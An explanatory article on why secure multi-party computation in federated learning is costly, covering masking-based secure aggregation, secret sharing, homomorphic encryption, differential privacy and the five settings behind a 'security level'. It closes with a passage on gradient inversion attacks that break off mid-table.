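# The cost of secure multi-party computation in federated learning and the pressure to lower its security level

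## Federated learning, secure computation and the meaning of "security level"

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant ("client" in many papers) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a better shared model. Google researchers introduced the term in 2016 with phones in mind. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has since used the technique for next-word prediction on Android and Apple for Siri's speech recognition, and that other groups have trained models on medical records from several hospitals and on financial data from partner banks.

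In federated learning, the model updates a participant sends can reveal information about its data, even though the data itself is never sent. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a result from private inputs and learn only that result. It lets the server obtain the combined updates while each participant's own updates stay hidden. This protection adds network traffic, computation and waiting time. Protocols come in stronger and weaker versions, and the weaker ones usually add less. This raises the question of whether the people who run federated learning have reason to settle for the weaker versions, and what they would expose by doing so.

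### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual pattern of training, which proceeds in rounds. The server first picks some participants; a phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends them a training program and the current model, a long list of numbers called weights. Each participant runs the program on its own data and ends up with slightly different weights. The difference is its update, a list as long as the model. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model, and the next round begins. If three participants send +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5 for one weight, the average is +0.2 and the weight rises by that much. A typical model trained on phones needs between 500 and 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

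*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) points out that the server needs only the average of the updates, so hiding individual updates does not impair training. An individual update can reveal words that a phone's owner has typed, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, reports that a curious collector can extract whole training examples from a single update.

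### Phones and organisations

"Cross-device" federated learning, among phones, and "cross-silo" federated learning, among hospitals or banks, share this round but little else. The typical figures below come from Avent and colleagues.

| | Phones | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Up to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in a round | 2 to 100 |
| Availability | A fraction at any time; 5% or more of a round's devices drop out | Almost always available |
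| Usual bottleneck | Often communication | Computation or communication |
| Continuity | Mostly new devices in each round | The same participants throughout |

These differences limit the choice of cryptography. A hospital can keep keys from one round to the next and address the other hospitals by name. A phone will probably take part only once and generally cannot connect directly to another phone, so messages between phones pass through the same server from which the protocol is meant to hide their data. Much of the work on MPC for machine learning assumes a few organisations or a small group of computing servers, and its protocols require too much communication to be adapted easily to phones.

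Who chooses the protection also differs. Google decides which protocol Gboard, its Android keyboard, will run. The owner of a phone can opt out and, with substantial effort, could check whether the program on the phone applied the promised protection. Organisations that train a model together have to agree on the protection among themselves. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had experience of such projects, and found that the most common point of failure was negotiation over matters like infrastructure cost, privacy and incentives.

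### A total that nobody can take apart

*Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) explains the standard definition of security for MPC by comparing a real protocol with an imaginary world. In that world, an incorruptible outsider collects everyone's input in private, does the computation and gives each party its result. A protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in the real exchange of messages than in the imaginary world. This implies that no party learns more than its own output (privacy) and that the output is right (correctness).

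For example, parties can compute a sum without the helper. Three clinics, A, B and C, hold the numbers 7, 12 and 5 and want to know only the total. They agree to keep just the last two digits of every sum, so that 107 counts as 7. Each clinic splits its number into three secret shares by drawing two at random between 0 and 99 and picking the third so that all three add up to its number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other clinics.

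| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number, 7 | 61 | 20 | 26 | 107 → 7 |
| B's number, 12 | 35 | 90 | 87 | 212 → 12 |
| C's number, 5 | 48 | 3 | 54 | 105 → 5 |
| Column total | 144 → 44 | 113 → 13 | 167 → 67 | 124 → 24 |

Each clinic then adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. The three totals, 44, 13 and 67, add up to 24 modulo 100, which is 7 + 12 + 5. B would have been just as likely to receive 20 from A if A's number had been 70. Someone who saw two of A's shares would still find every number from 0 to 99 equally possible, because the missing share could be anything.

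The clinics can still learn something from the total. A can subtract its own 7 and work out that the other two hold 17 between them. If A and B share their numbers, they can work out that C has 5. No protocol for this sum could prevent that, because they need only the total and their own numbers. Lindell warns more generally that MPC secures the process and not the output. In a sum over a thousand phones, 999 of them would have to collude to learn the remaining phone's value by the same subtraction.

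For a real update, participants round decimals to whole numbers in a fixed range, then repeat the procedure for every number in the list, which may contain millions. If C drops out before announcing its 67, the others cannot compute the total. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by using Shamir's secret sharing, in which any *t* of the *n* shares are enough to recover the secret and *t* − 1 of them reveal nothing about it.

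### What each technique hides, and from whom

Secure aggregation is MPC for a single task, adding up model updates. The server obtains the sum, but each update stays hidden from the server and the other participants. In the best-known protocol, by Bonawitz and colleagues, participants add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel in the sum.

General MPC on secret shares can compute any function, including the training of a neural network. Participants typically split their inputs among a few servers, which compute on the shares and never hold a readable input or intermediate result unless too many of them collude. *Towards Multi-party Computation for Secure Federated Learning Aggregation* applies this approach to the averaging step. Cryptographers have known for decades that any function can be computed securely, even when parties cheat, but Avent and colleagues note that the generic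 solutions are often too slow to use.

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a server without the key can add up encrypted updates but cannot read them. In one common design, all participants share a key that the server lacks. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, points out that one participant could then let the server decrypt everyone's updates by passing it the key. Splitting the key so that at least *t* participants must cooperate to decrypt addresses this weakness but requires more communication. *Encrypted federated learning for secure decentralized collaboration in cancer image analysis* did not split the key. Its experiments, which simulated several institutions inside one institution's network, used the same key pair on every node, on the grounds that the parties trusted one another. This avoided the problem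 of distributing keys.

Differential privacy works on the result. Someone adds calibrated noise, so that the result would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. Formally, a randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data and any set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ.

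Leaving aside the tiny δ, ε = 1 means that one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. This protects people against anyone who later sees or uses the model. It does not by itself protect them against the server. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, report that Google launched more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, under the assumption that the server honestly adds the noise. (At the upper end the formula allows a factor of several hundred thousand.)

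MPC and differential privacy therefore address different privacy problems, and engineers can combine them. Each phone adds a little noise to its update, secure aggregation hides the individual updates, and the total noise in the sum is large enough to give meaningful privacy protection.

Google has since adopted a different system for Gboard, which previously relied on secure aggregation. In the new system, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data to trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that run only approved and publicly logged code. The system's security depends on the hardware, whereas MPC relies on splitting secrets among parties.

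### Five settings behind one phrase

The security level of a federated system that uses MPC means all the protections in force. It has five settings: what kind of attacker the protocol withstands, how many parties may collude, how much of each update is protected, how fresh the secrets are, and how long the keys are.

Cryptographers often use "security level" to mean key length alone. Avent and colleagues, for example, describe an attacker who cannot break cryptography at "a particular security level σ" and use a separate symbol for the fraction of participants the attacker controls. A vendor who promises "128-bit security" has fixed only one of five settings, and a hospital that accepts the promise could still be sending half of its update in the clear.

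**The assumed attacker.** Semi-honest security protects against parties that follow the protocol but study everything they see, also called "honest-but-curious" or "passive" parties. On a company's server, such an attacker would be an intruder or employee who can store and analyse all incoming data but cannot install new code. Lindell considers this a rather weak model that protects against inadvertent leaks but is often insufficient today.

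Malicious security protects against parties that may break the protocol in any way. The toy sum lacks this protection. If clinic B announces 14 instead of 13, the total becomes 25 and nobody notices. Even malicious security cannot stop B from entering a false number at the start and then following the protocol.

Covert security lies between the two. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, had in mind companies and institutions that would cheat if they could get away with it but would not risk the embarrassment of being caught. Under their definition, honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor. In their basic two-party protocol, one side prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives a deterrence factor of 1/2. Using ten copies raises it to 9/10.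 A cheater who escapes detection may learn another party's private input. Zhou, Tofigh and colleagues, in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Machine Learning*, think this model fits most companies and institutions.

Many federated systems start at the bottom of this scale. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that when participants hold the same kind of data about different people, as phones do, the usual assumption is that the participants are honest and the server is honest-but-curious. Where a system starts there, nobody can save money by lowering this setting further, and they can only decline to raise it.

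The **collusion threshold** is the largest number of parties that can pool what they know without learning another party's input. Honest-majority protocols require that fewer than half of the computing parties be corrupt, while dishonest-majority protocols remain secure even if all but one are.

Suppose ten hospitals split their updates among three servers, as in the toy sum. Any two servers that pool their shares learn nothing about a single hospital, so the threshold is two, but the round fails if one server goes down. If the hospitals instead use Shamir's scheme, with any two of the three shares enough for reconstruction, the round survives the loss of one server but the threshold drops to one. Designers may therefore accept a lower threshold to make the system more reliable, even if they are not trying to save money.

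A protocol can hide every number in an update or only some, such as the weights that seem most revealing, and send the rest to the server in readable form. Protecting fewer numbers predictably reduces encryption and traffic, but the risk is harder to judge because it depends on what an attacker can infer from the readable part.

Security depends partly on whether participants draw new random numbers and keys for every round or reuse old ones. Suppose clinic A's number rises from 7 yesterday to 9 today, and A reuses its first two shares, 61 and 20. The third share must then change from 26 to 28. Clinic C receives the third share on both days, so it can tell that A's number rose by two, although it could have learned nothing from either share alone.

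Protocols usually aim for 128 bits of computational security and about 40 bits of statistical security. With 128 bits of computational security, the best known attack needs around 2^128 steps, far more than any computer can perform. With 40 bits of statistical security, the chance of a failure is at most about 2^−40, or one in a trillion, regardless of an attacker's computing power. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, a single security parameter, *k*, determines the length of the keys and the size of the shares into which participants split them, so longer keys mean somewhat longer messages.

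The amount of noise added for differential privacy is a separate choice. A system can have strong settings on all five counts and still publish a model that reveals too much about someone in the training data.

### From cost to harm

The claim at issue is that MPC is expensive, that participants in federated learning therefore have reason to lower one or more of the five settings, and that once they do, private data leaks or somebody tampers with the result. Each step could be wrong. The cost may be small for a task as simple as addition, a lower setting may save little, the party that chooses the setting may not be the one that pays for it, and a weaker setting may expose nothing that a real attacker could use.

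Little published work supports the whole chain from high cost to pressure for lower security. Yang and colleagues write that one can build MPC "under lower security requirement in exchange for efficiency", but they do not say that participants want this. *Fairness and Privacy-Preserving in Federated Learning* (2023) repeats the remark in almost the same words. Another survey, *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020), does discuss motives, but it predicts that high overhead may discourage participants from collaborating at all. In *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in IoT Systems*, Cartmell and Williams (2026) describe a fundamental trade-off between strong privacy and efficiency for small networked devices such as sensors, but they base it on scores they assigned from the existing literature and did not measure what operators choose. The interviews by Kuo and colleagues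 come closer to actual decisions, at least among organisations. They found that these systems were expensive to engineer, but few interviewees named communication efficiency as a major challenge.

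## Where the cost of secure computation comes from

Secure aggregation takes milliseconds in some federated systems and minutes in others, depending mainly on how many participants there are, how many of them disconnect and how long the updates are. The 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues illustrates this well because one can count nearly all of its work by hand.

### Masks that cancel

The protocol hides each update with random numbers that pairs of participants share. In the earlier example, clinics A, B and C hold 7, 12 and 5 and keep only the last two digits of every sum. A and B agree on the random number 40, A and C on 85, and B and C on 23. In each pair, the clinic with the earlier letter adds the number and the other subtracts it.

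| | Own number | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +40 +85 | 132 → 32 |
| B | 12 | −40 +23 | −5 → 95 |
| C | 5 | −85 −23 | −103 → 97 |
| Sum | 24 | 0 | 224 → 24 |

Each clinic sends the server one number, and the masks disappear when the server adds the three together.

This scheme is impractical on phones for two reasons. First, an update with a million entries needs a million random numbers for every pair of phones, which is too many to send. Second, if C disconnects before uploading, the server adds 32 and 95 and gets 27 instead of 19, because the masks that A and B shared with C are still in the sum.

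### The protocol step by step

Each participant first creates two key pairs, each with a private and a public key, and sends the public keys to the server, which forwards them to everyone. Any two participants can then compute the same secret number by each combining their own private key with the other's public key, a method called Diffie-Hellman key agreement. The server receives only the public keys and cannot compute the secret number from them. Participants use one key pair to encrypt the messages they send each other through the server, and the other to produce seeds for the masks. A seed is a short random number that a pseudorandom generator stretches into a list of any length, and the same seed always gives the same list. Two participants who share a seed can therefore each produce a million matching masks without sending them.

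Next, participants prepare for dropouts. Each draws another seed, for a mask that no other participant uses. It then uses Shamir's scheme to split this seed and its private mask key into shares, so that any *t* participants can together restore them. It encrypts one share of each for every other participant and sends these shares through the server.

Only after this does a participant upload anything that depends on its data. Participant *u* sends

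*y*ᵤ = *x*ᵤ + PRG(*b*ᵤ) + Σ_{v>u} PRG(*s*ᵤ,ᵥ) − Σ_{v<u} PRG(*s*ᵤ,ᵥ)  (mod *R*),

where *x*ᵤ is its update, *b*ᵤ its own seed, *s*ᵤ,ᵥ the seed it shares with participant *v*, PRG the pseudorandom generator and *R* the number at which sums wrap around, like 100 in the clinics' example.

Finally, the server removes the masks that have not cancelled. For each participant whose upload arrived, the others send their shares of its own seed, and the server subtracts the mask generated from that seed. For each participant who dropped out, the survivors send their shares of its mask key. The server uses the key to recompute the seeds the dropped participant shared with the survivors, then removes the leftover masks from the sum. If fewer than *t* participants remain, the round fails.

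The participant's own mask protects its update if the upload arrives late. The server may give up on a slow phone, collect the shares of its pairwise mask key and then receive the delayed upload. With only pairwise masks, the server could then remove them all and read the update. The participant's own mask prevents this, provided that honest participants never release shares of both the pairwise mask key and the own mask for the same phone.

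### Why the work grows with the square

The table counts the work for *n* participants with updates of *m* numbers, when *d* participants drop out just before uploading.

| Step | Each participant | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Sends 2 public keys and receives 2(*n* − 1) | Forwards every key to everyone |
| Sharing of seeds | Sends and receives 2(*n* − 1) shares; about *n*² steps of arithmetic to create them | Forwards *n*(*n* − 1) encrypted messages |
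| Masked upload | Expands *n* masks of *m* numbers | Adds up the uploads |
| Recovery | Sends *n* shares | Removes *n* − *d* own masks and *d*(*n* − *d*) pairwise masks |

Suppose 1,000 phones train a model with a million parameters. They send each parameter as a 4-byte whole number, scaled so that the sum of all 1,000 also fits into 4 bytes. Each phone expands 999 pairwise masks and one of its own, so it generates 4 GB of pseudorandom numbers to protect a 4 MB update. Together the phones generate 4 TB. With 2,000 phones, each would generate 8 GB and the total would be 16 TB, because twice as many phones would each expand twice as many masks.

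If every phone stays connected, the server has to remove only the 1,000 phones' individual masks, which means generating another 4 GB. If 100 phones (10%) drop out, each leaves an uncancelled mask in each of the remaining 900 phones' uploads. The server then has to rebuild 90,000 pairwise masks as well as the remaining phones' 900 individual masks. This comes to about 364 GB, roughly ninety times as much as with no dropouts.

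Bonawitz and colleagues measured this effect with a Java prototype that ran on a single processor thread, with updates of 100,000 numbers. They left out the signatures and the additional exchange that protect against a server that breaks the rules. These are the server's computing times for one round:

| Participants | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
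| 1,000 | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

With dropouts, doubling the number of participants nearly tripled the server's computation time, less than the fourfold increase in masks. Each participant needed 0.8 seconds in a group of 500 and 1.7 seconds in a group of 1,000, with or without dropouts. Expanding the masks accounted for almost all computation by both the server and the participants, while key agreement and secret sharing required very little. At the prototype's speed, the example with a million parameters and 100 dropouts would take the server about half an hour. An operator can shorten the wait by spreading the masks over many processors, but the total amount of work stays the same.

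*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system, reports that quadratic costs, above all on the server, limited each run of the protocol to hundreds of users. Google therefore divided the phones into groups, ran the protocol within each group and added up the group totals without further protection. Splitting 1,000 phones into ten groups of 100 reduces the number of pairs to about a tenth, but the server then learns ten partial sums, each combining at most 100 updates instead of 1,000. Later protocols save work by letting each participant exchange masks with only a few others, which also changes how many parties must collude to expose an update.

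### What the extra traffic consists of

Traffic grows much more slowly than computation, because phones send seeds and not masks. Bonawitz and colleagues give the total for one participant as a multiple of what it would send without protection. With keys and shares of 256 bits each, the factor is

(256 · (7*n* − 4) + *m* · ⌈log₂ *R*⌉) / (*m* · ⌈log₂ *R*_U⌉),

where *R*_U is the number of values that one entry of an update can take. The first term in the numerator stands for keys and shares, and the second for the masked update.

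The masked update is longer than the original because it needs room for the sum. A 16-bit entry can be as large as 65,535, so the sum of 1,024 such entries can exceed 67 million and needs 26 bits. Masks have to cover this whole range, so each participant sends 26 bits per entry instead of 16, which alone lengthens the update by a factor of 1.625. The next table breaks down the three factors the paper reports for 16-bit entries.

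| Participants | Entries per update | Added by wider entries | Added by keys and shares | Total factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (1,024) | 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 0.63 | 0.11 | 1.73 |
| 2¹⁴ (16,384) | 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 0.88 | 1.75 | 3.62 |
| 2¹⁴ (16,384) | 2²⁴ (about 17 million) | 0.88 | 0.11 | 1.98 |

Wider entries make up more than 80% of the excess in the first and last rows, which show the two factors people usually quote. Keys and shares matter when many participants send fairly short updates, as in the middle row. Stevens, Near and Skalka (2022) find in *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* that in the extreme case of a list of only 100 numbers, the traffic factor is about as large as the number of partners each participant has. Masking therefore suits neural networks, whose updates are long, better than it suits small statistics.

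### Computing more than a sum

Ordinary federated averaging needs only sums. For anything else, such as taking a median of the updates, the amount of computation and communication that general MPC requires depends on the operations involved.

Addition takes very little time because servers can add the shares they hold without sending a message, as the clinics did in the toy sum. They can also multiply shares by a number that everyone knows without sending a message.

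Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder. If three servers hold *x* as *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ and *y* as *y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃, the product contains terms like *x*₁*y*₂, and no single server knows both factors. The usual remedy, which Donald Beaver introduced in 1991, is a multiplication triple: shares of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c* = *ab*, which the servers prepare in advance. To multiply, the servers announce their shares of *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, so that everyone learns these two differences, *d* and *e*. They reveal nothing about *x* and *y*, because *a* and *b* are random and unknown. The product is then

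*xy* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*,

and since *d* and *e* are now public, each server can work out its share of the right-hand side alone.

For example, let *x* = 7 and *y* = 12, again keeping only the last two digits, and let the triple be *a* = 31, *b* = 45 and *c* = 95 (the last two digits of 31 · 45 = 1,395). The servers learn *d* = 76 and *e* = 67. The formula gives 95 + 76 · 45 + 67 · 31 + 76 · 67 = 10,684, which ends in 84, the product of 7 and 12.

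Every multiplication uses up one triple, requires each server to announce two numbers, and takes one exchange of messages. Servers cannot safely reuse a triple, since the difference between two announcements would reveal the difference between two hidden numbers. Preparing triples requires heavier cryptography, such as homomorphic encryption, or an outsider whom all servers trust to hand them out. The servers can prepare triples overnight, which makes the later computation faster, but they still have to do the work and store the results.

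Comparisons take far more work than additions. A server's share doesn't reveal whether the hidden number is large or small, because the shares wrap around. To compare two numbers, the servers have to convert their shares into shares of single bits and work through those bits. For a 32-bit number, this takes dozens of small multiplications over several successive exchanges between the servers. Neural networks require many such comparisons, because a common type of artificial neuron passes on its value if it is above zero and outputs zero otherwise.

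Servers can process all neurons in a layer at the same time, but each layer has to wait for the previous one. Suppose a network has ten layers, each layer needs one message exchange for its multiplications and six for its comparisons, and each exchange between distant servers takes 50 milliseconds. The servers then spend 3.5 seconds waiting each time they pass a batch of examples through the network, not counting computation or the second pass that adjusts the weights. Secure aggregation needs only a few exchanges per training round, after each participant has trained on its own readable data.

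General MPC can also compute a plain sum, but Bonawitz and colleagues rejected it for phones because it requires sending too much data. In protocols based on secret sharing, each user sends a share of its entire update to several other parties, and every share is as long as the update. Sending a 4 MB update to three servers takes 12 MB, which is little for a hospital. If phones did the computing for one another, each would need many recipients so that the round could survive dropouts, and with 100 recipients each phone would send 400 MB.

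### Who pays for what

Secure aggregation costs traffic, computation, memory and time, and different parties pay for them.

In the example with 1,000 phones, keys and shares add about 0.22 MB of traffic to each phone's 4 MB update. The server handles about 4.2 GB and forwards nearly a million encrypted messages. Phones normally take part only on unmetered wi-fi, so the extra data rarely costs their owners money, but it does use up any data allowance the operator has set. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) points out that protection that used less data would leave room for more models or more rounds within a user's quota. The extra traffic therefore reduces the amount of training the operator can do.

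Users' phones compute the masks, and the operator does the computation for recovery. When phones drop out, almost all the extra computation falls to the operator, because the remaining phones compute for about as long as before.

**Memory** is a minor requirement. A phone can generate part of a mask, add it to the update and discard it, so it never has to hold all 4 GB at once. The server keeps a running total and, in the example, about 30 MB of shares. General MPC needs more memory, since a million multiplications require each server to store three million shares of triples.

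**Waiting** affects everyone, because at each step the server has to wait for the slowest phone it still wants to include. It can set a shorter time limit, but then it counts more phones as dropouts and has more masks to rebuild. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) describes these repeated waits and recovery steps as an obstacle to large deployments, and proposes that a small committee of participants add up secret shares of the updates.

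Bonawitz and colleagues also ran their protocol between data centres in different places. With 1,000 participants and no deliberate dropouts, a participant took 23.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 seconds for the computation alone in the earlier test. The comparison is rough because this test used longer entries and machines that were busy with other work, but network delays and waiting probably explain much of the gap.

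Secure computation may cause a noticeable delay even for a few hospitals with good connections. In *The FeatureCloud AI Store for Federated Learning in Biomedicine and Beyond*, Matschinske, Späth and colleagues (2021) present a platform on which medical institutions run ready-made federated programs. Its optional MPC adds an iteration before each aggregation and doubles the total runtime in most cases. They evaluated the platform with two to eight participants and datasets of around 500 records. At that size the arithmetic takes little time, so an additional exchange of messages lengthens the runtime by a large proportion. Doubling a job of a few minutes is easy to accept, and a project that trains a large model for days would spend a smaller share of its time on messages.

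### Small federations in 2026

Two recent systems contradict the claim that MPC is always expensive, though both had easy conditions.

In *SecFD-FL*, Rashid, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that forecasts demand for charging electric cars. The participants were five charging stations in Palo Alto in one experiment and five cars in another. The model had 46,860 parameters and took up 183 KB. Each pair of participants agreed on a secret once, which took 640 bytes in total for all ten pairs. After that, generating masks added no traffic. It took each participant about 10 milliseconds per round, compared with several seconds for training, and about half a second over all 50 rounds.

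These figures fit the count above. A participant with four partners and 46,860 parameters generates fewer than 200,000 random numbers per round, while a phone in the earlier example generates a billion. The system also omits some protection. Rashid and colleagues describe no recovery from dropouts, so one missing station would spoil the sum. They derive the masks for all rounds from the same pairwise secrets and draw the masks from a bell curve with a large spread. Uniform numbers that wrap around hide an update completely, whereas bell-curve noise only makes it very hard to recover. These omissions explain little of the speed, because with five participants, uniform masks would be about as quick to generate and dropout recovery would add few messages.

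*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) uses the other approach, the one from the toy sum. In its system, DDP-SA, each participant adds noise to its update for differential privacy, splits the result into three shares and sends them to three intermediate servers. MPC made up 7.88% of a participant's computing time per round, or 47 of 595 milliseconds. Nearly all of that time was spent transmitting the shares, while creating them took half a millisecond.

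That percentage understates MPC's overhead. Most of the remaining 92% went into limiting the size of the gradients, which differential privacy requires but MPC alone does not. MPC without the noise raised the total training time from 112 to 138 minutes, an increase of 23%. The model had only three parameters, because its task was to learn the formula *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1, so the experiment hardly tested the overhead that grows with model size. With three servers, a participant uploads three times as much data, which is nine numbers instead of three here but would be 12 MB instead of 4 MB for a million parameters. Wei and colleagues left this traffic out of their main comparison, which counts only what the central server sends and receives. Like SecFD-FL, the system cannot finish a round if one of the three servers fails to deliver its total.

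Masking keeps uploads short but makes each participant generate more random numbers as the group grows. With secret sharing, a participant's work does not depend on the size of the group, but its upload grows in proportion to the number of servers.

The growth that the count predicts reappears in larger groups. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) simulated 10, 40 and 70 participants training a model on recordings of brain activity. The overhead of basic secure aggregation rose substantially with the number of participants. Variants that withstand cheating have more overhead than the semi-honest one.

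Some of the highest overheads reported for private federated learning come from homomorphic encryption, not from masking or secret sharing. In *SafeLM* (2026), encrypting updates with Paillier, a long-established homomorphic scheme, made a round take 18.6 times as long on a single processor thread, although the paper estimates that graphics chips could reduce this to about three times. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) compared two ways of adding protection to a system that already used homomorphic encryption. Removing a mask took the server 0.0014 seconds per participant, while an additional layer of RSA encryption took 12 or 19.3 seconds, depending on key length. For 1,000 participants, that is 1.4 seconds versus more than three hours. A survey or sales pitch that groups all "cryptographic protection" together can therefore make masking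 seem much slower than it is.

### Batteries and small devices

Published energy measurements cover federated training and homomorphic encryption better than they cover masking. *Moss* (2025) measured the energy phones used over five rounds of training without secure aggregation, then multiplied the average per round by the number of rounds needed to estimate the total for a full run. Its own method was estimated to use 7.2 kilojoules on average, or 10.8% of a Huawei Mate X3's battery. The estimates for one group of competing methods went up to 79.6 kilojoules, more than the phone's full battery holds.

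Masking would probably add little to this on a phone that takes part once. At the Java prototype's speed, a desktop processor would take about 18 seconds to generate 4 GB of masks. If a phone needed a minute and drew 5 watts, it would use 300 joules, less than half a percent of the same battery. This is a rough estimate, and a phone that joined hundreds of rounds would use proportionally more energy.

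Sensors and other small networked devices may use more energy to send data than to compute. *Federated Learning for Energy Constrained IoT devices* (2023), a review, notes that communication generally takes more energy than processing for an equivalent number of operations. Protocols that save computation by sending more data are therefore less attractive for these devices than their running times suggest. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (Emmaka and Tran, 2025) combines homomorphic encryption with masks so that a device uploads only one message per round. The cryptography took less than a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, but made the message about twelve times as long, so a device would have to transmit about 48 MB for a 4 MB update.

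*Privacy-preserving Federated Learning based on Multi-key Homomorphic Encryption* (2021) measured power draw on small Jetson Nano computers. Encrypted training drew about 2.4 watts, 24% of the device's maximum, and the paper concludes that the scheme is suitable for such devices. But watts measure only how fast a device uses energy. A protocol that draws the same power for ten times as long uses ten times as much energy, so the figure is of little use for estimating total energy use without the training time.

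### Updates the size of a language model

Updates to language models are so large that sending them is a problem even without protection. *FedKRSO* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters. A participant that adjusts all of them has to send 14 GB per round and needs at least 58 GB of memory for training, which rules out phones and most other small devices.

How much masking adds depends again on the number of participants. Ten hospitals would each expand ten masks of 7 billion numbers. This would take about 15 minutes per round at the speed of the 2017 prototype, and much less with faster software on several processors. The sum of ten 16-bit numbers fits into 20 bits, so each hospital's upload would grow from 14 to 17.5 GB, and keys and shares would add only a few kilobytes. Splitting the same update among three servers would require an upload of at least 42 GB. With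 a thousand participants, each would need more than a day to generate its masks at the prototype's speed.

Designers can reduce the overhead of secure computation by sending less data. *PREAMBLE* (2025) presents a method for adding up very long lists of numbers with two servers, at least one of which must be honest. Each device's traffic grows more slowly than the length of the list. The method also adds noise to the result for differential privacy.

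Many projects avoid long updates by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two narrow matrices for each large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA with a width of eight trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 256-fold reduction. *Federated Sketching LoRA* (2025) has each participant train only some columns of these narrow matrices, and shows that pairwise masks still cancel if two participants apply them only to the columns they have in common. This reduces masking work, traffic and local memory use. According to *FedKRSO*, however, federated methods based on LoRA do not yet perform as well as those in which participants adjust every parameter.

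## What an exposed update reveals

All this extra work is meant to stop anyone from reading an individual update, so its value depends on what someone could learn from one. In Sweden, concern about such leaks helped to end a medical project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority reviewed the pilot and concluded that someone might reconstruct private information from another participant's model weights, although this would be difficult. As a result, the pilot was not extended. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) describe the case in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* and warn that both excessive fear and false reassurance can do harm. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses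 the specific risks.

Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training data from an update. A gradient lists, for each weight in the model, how much the model's error would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, so an update from a single step is the gradient multiplied by a known constant.

### Reading a record out of one layer

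In a fully connected layer, each artificial neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, its bias. Suppose a hospital trains on a single patient who is 54 years old, has a blood pressure of 140 and has been admitted twice before. A neuron in the first layer computes

*z* = 54*w*₁ + 140*w*₂ + 2*w*₃ + *b*.

Let *c* stand for the effect of *z* on the model's error. Raising *w*₁ by a tiny amount raises *z* by 54 times that amount, so the gradient for *w*₁ is 54*c*. Likewise, the gradients for *w*₂ and *w*₃ are 140*c* and 2*c*. Raising the bias raises *z* by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is *c*.

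If *c* is 0.05, the update contains 2.7, 7 and 0.1 for the weights and 0.05 for the bias. Dividing the first three numbers by the last gives 54, 140 and 2, which is the patient's record. The attacker does not need to know *c*, because it cancels in the division.

Participants usually train on a batch of records at once, which mixes the records' gradients. If the batch also includes a second patient, aged 70, with a blood pressure of 120, no earlier admissions and a *c* of 0.15, the weight gradients add up to 13.2, 25 and 0.1, and the bias gradient to 0.2. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives an age of 66, a blood pressure of 125 and 0.5 earlier admissions, which describes neither patient.

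This mixing protects the patients only if both of their records affect the neuron. The usual type of neuron outputs zero when *z* is negative, so a record that makes *z* negative adds nothing to its gradients. In a layer with a thousand neurons, some may respond to only one record in the batch, and for those neurons the division returns that record exactly.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this by using each recovered record to recover others. The attacker uses its own copy of the model to compute what the recovered record contributed to the update, then subtracts it. A neuron that had responded to that record and one other is left with only the other's contribution, so the division works there too. The attacker also needs the record's label, the correct answer that the model was supposed to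 learn. It tries every possible label until the computed gradient matches the observed one. A match also confirms that the record is genuine and not a mixture.

The table gives the share of records that this attack recovered for a semi-honest server.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
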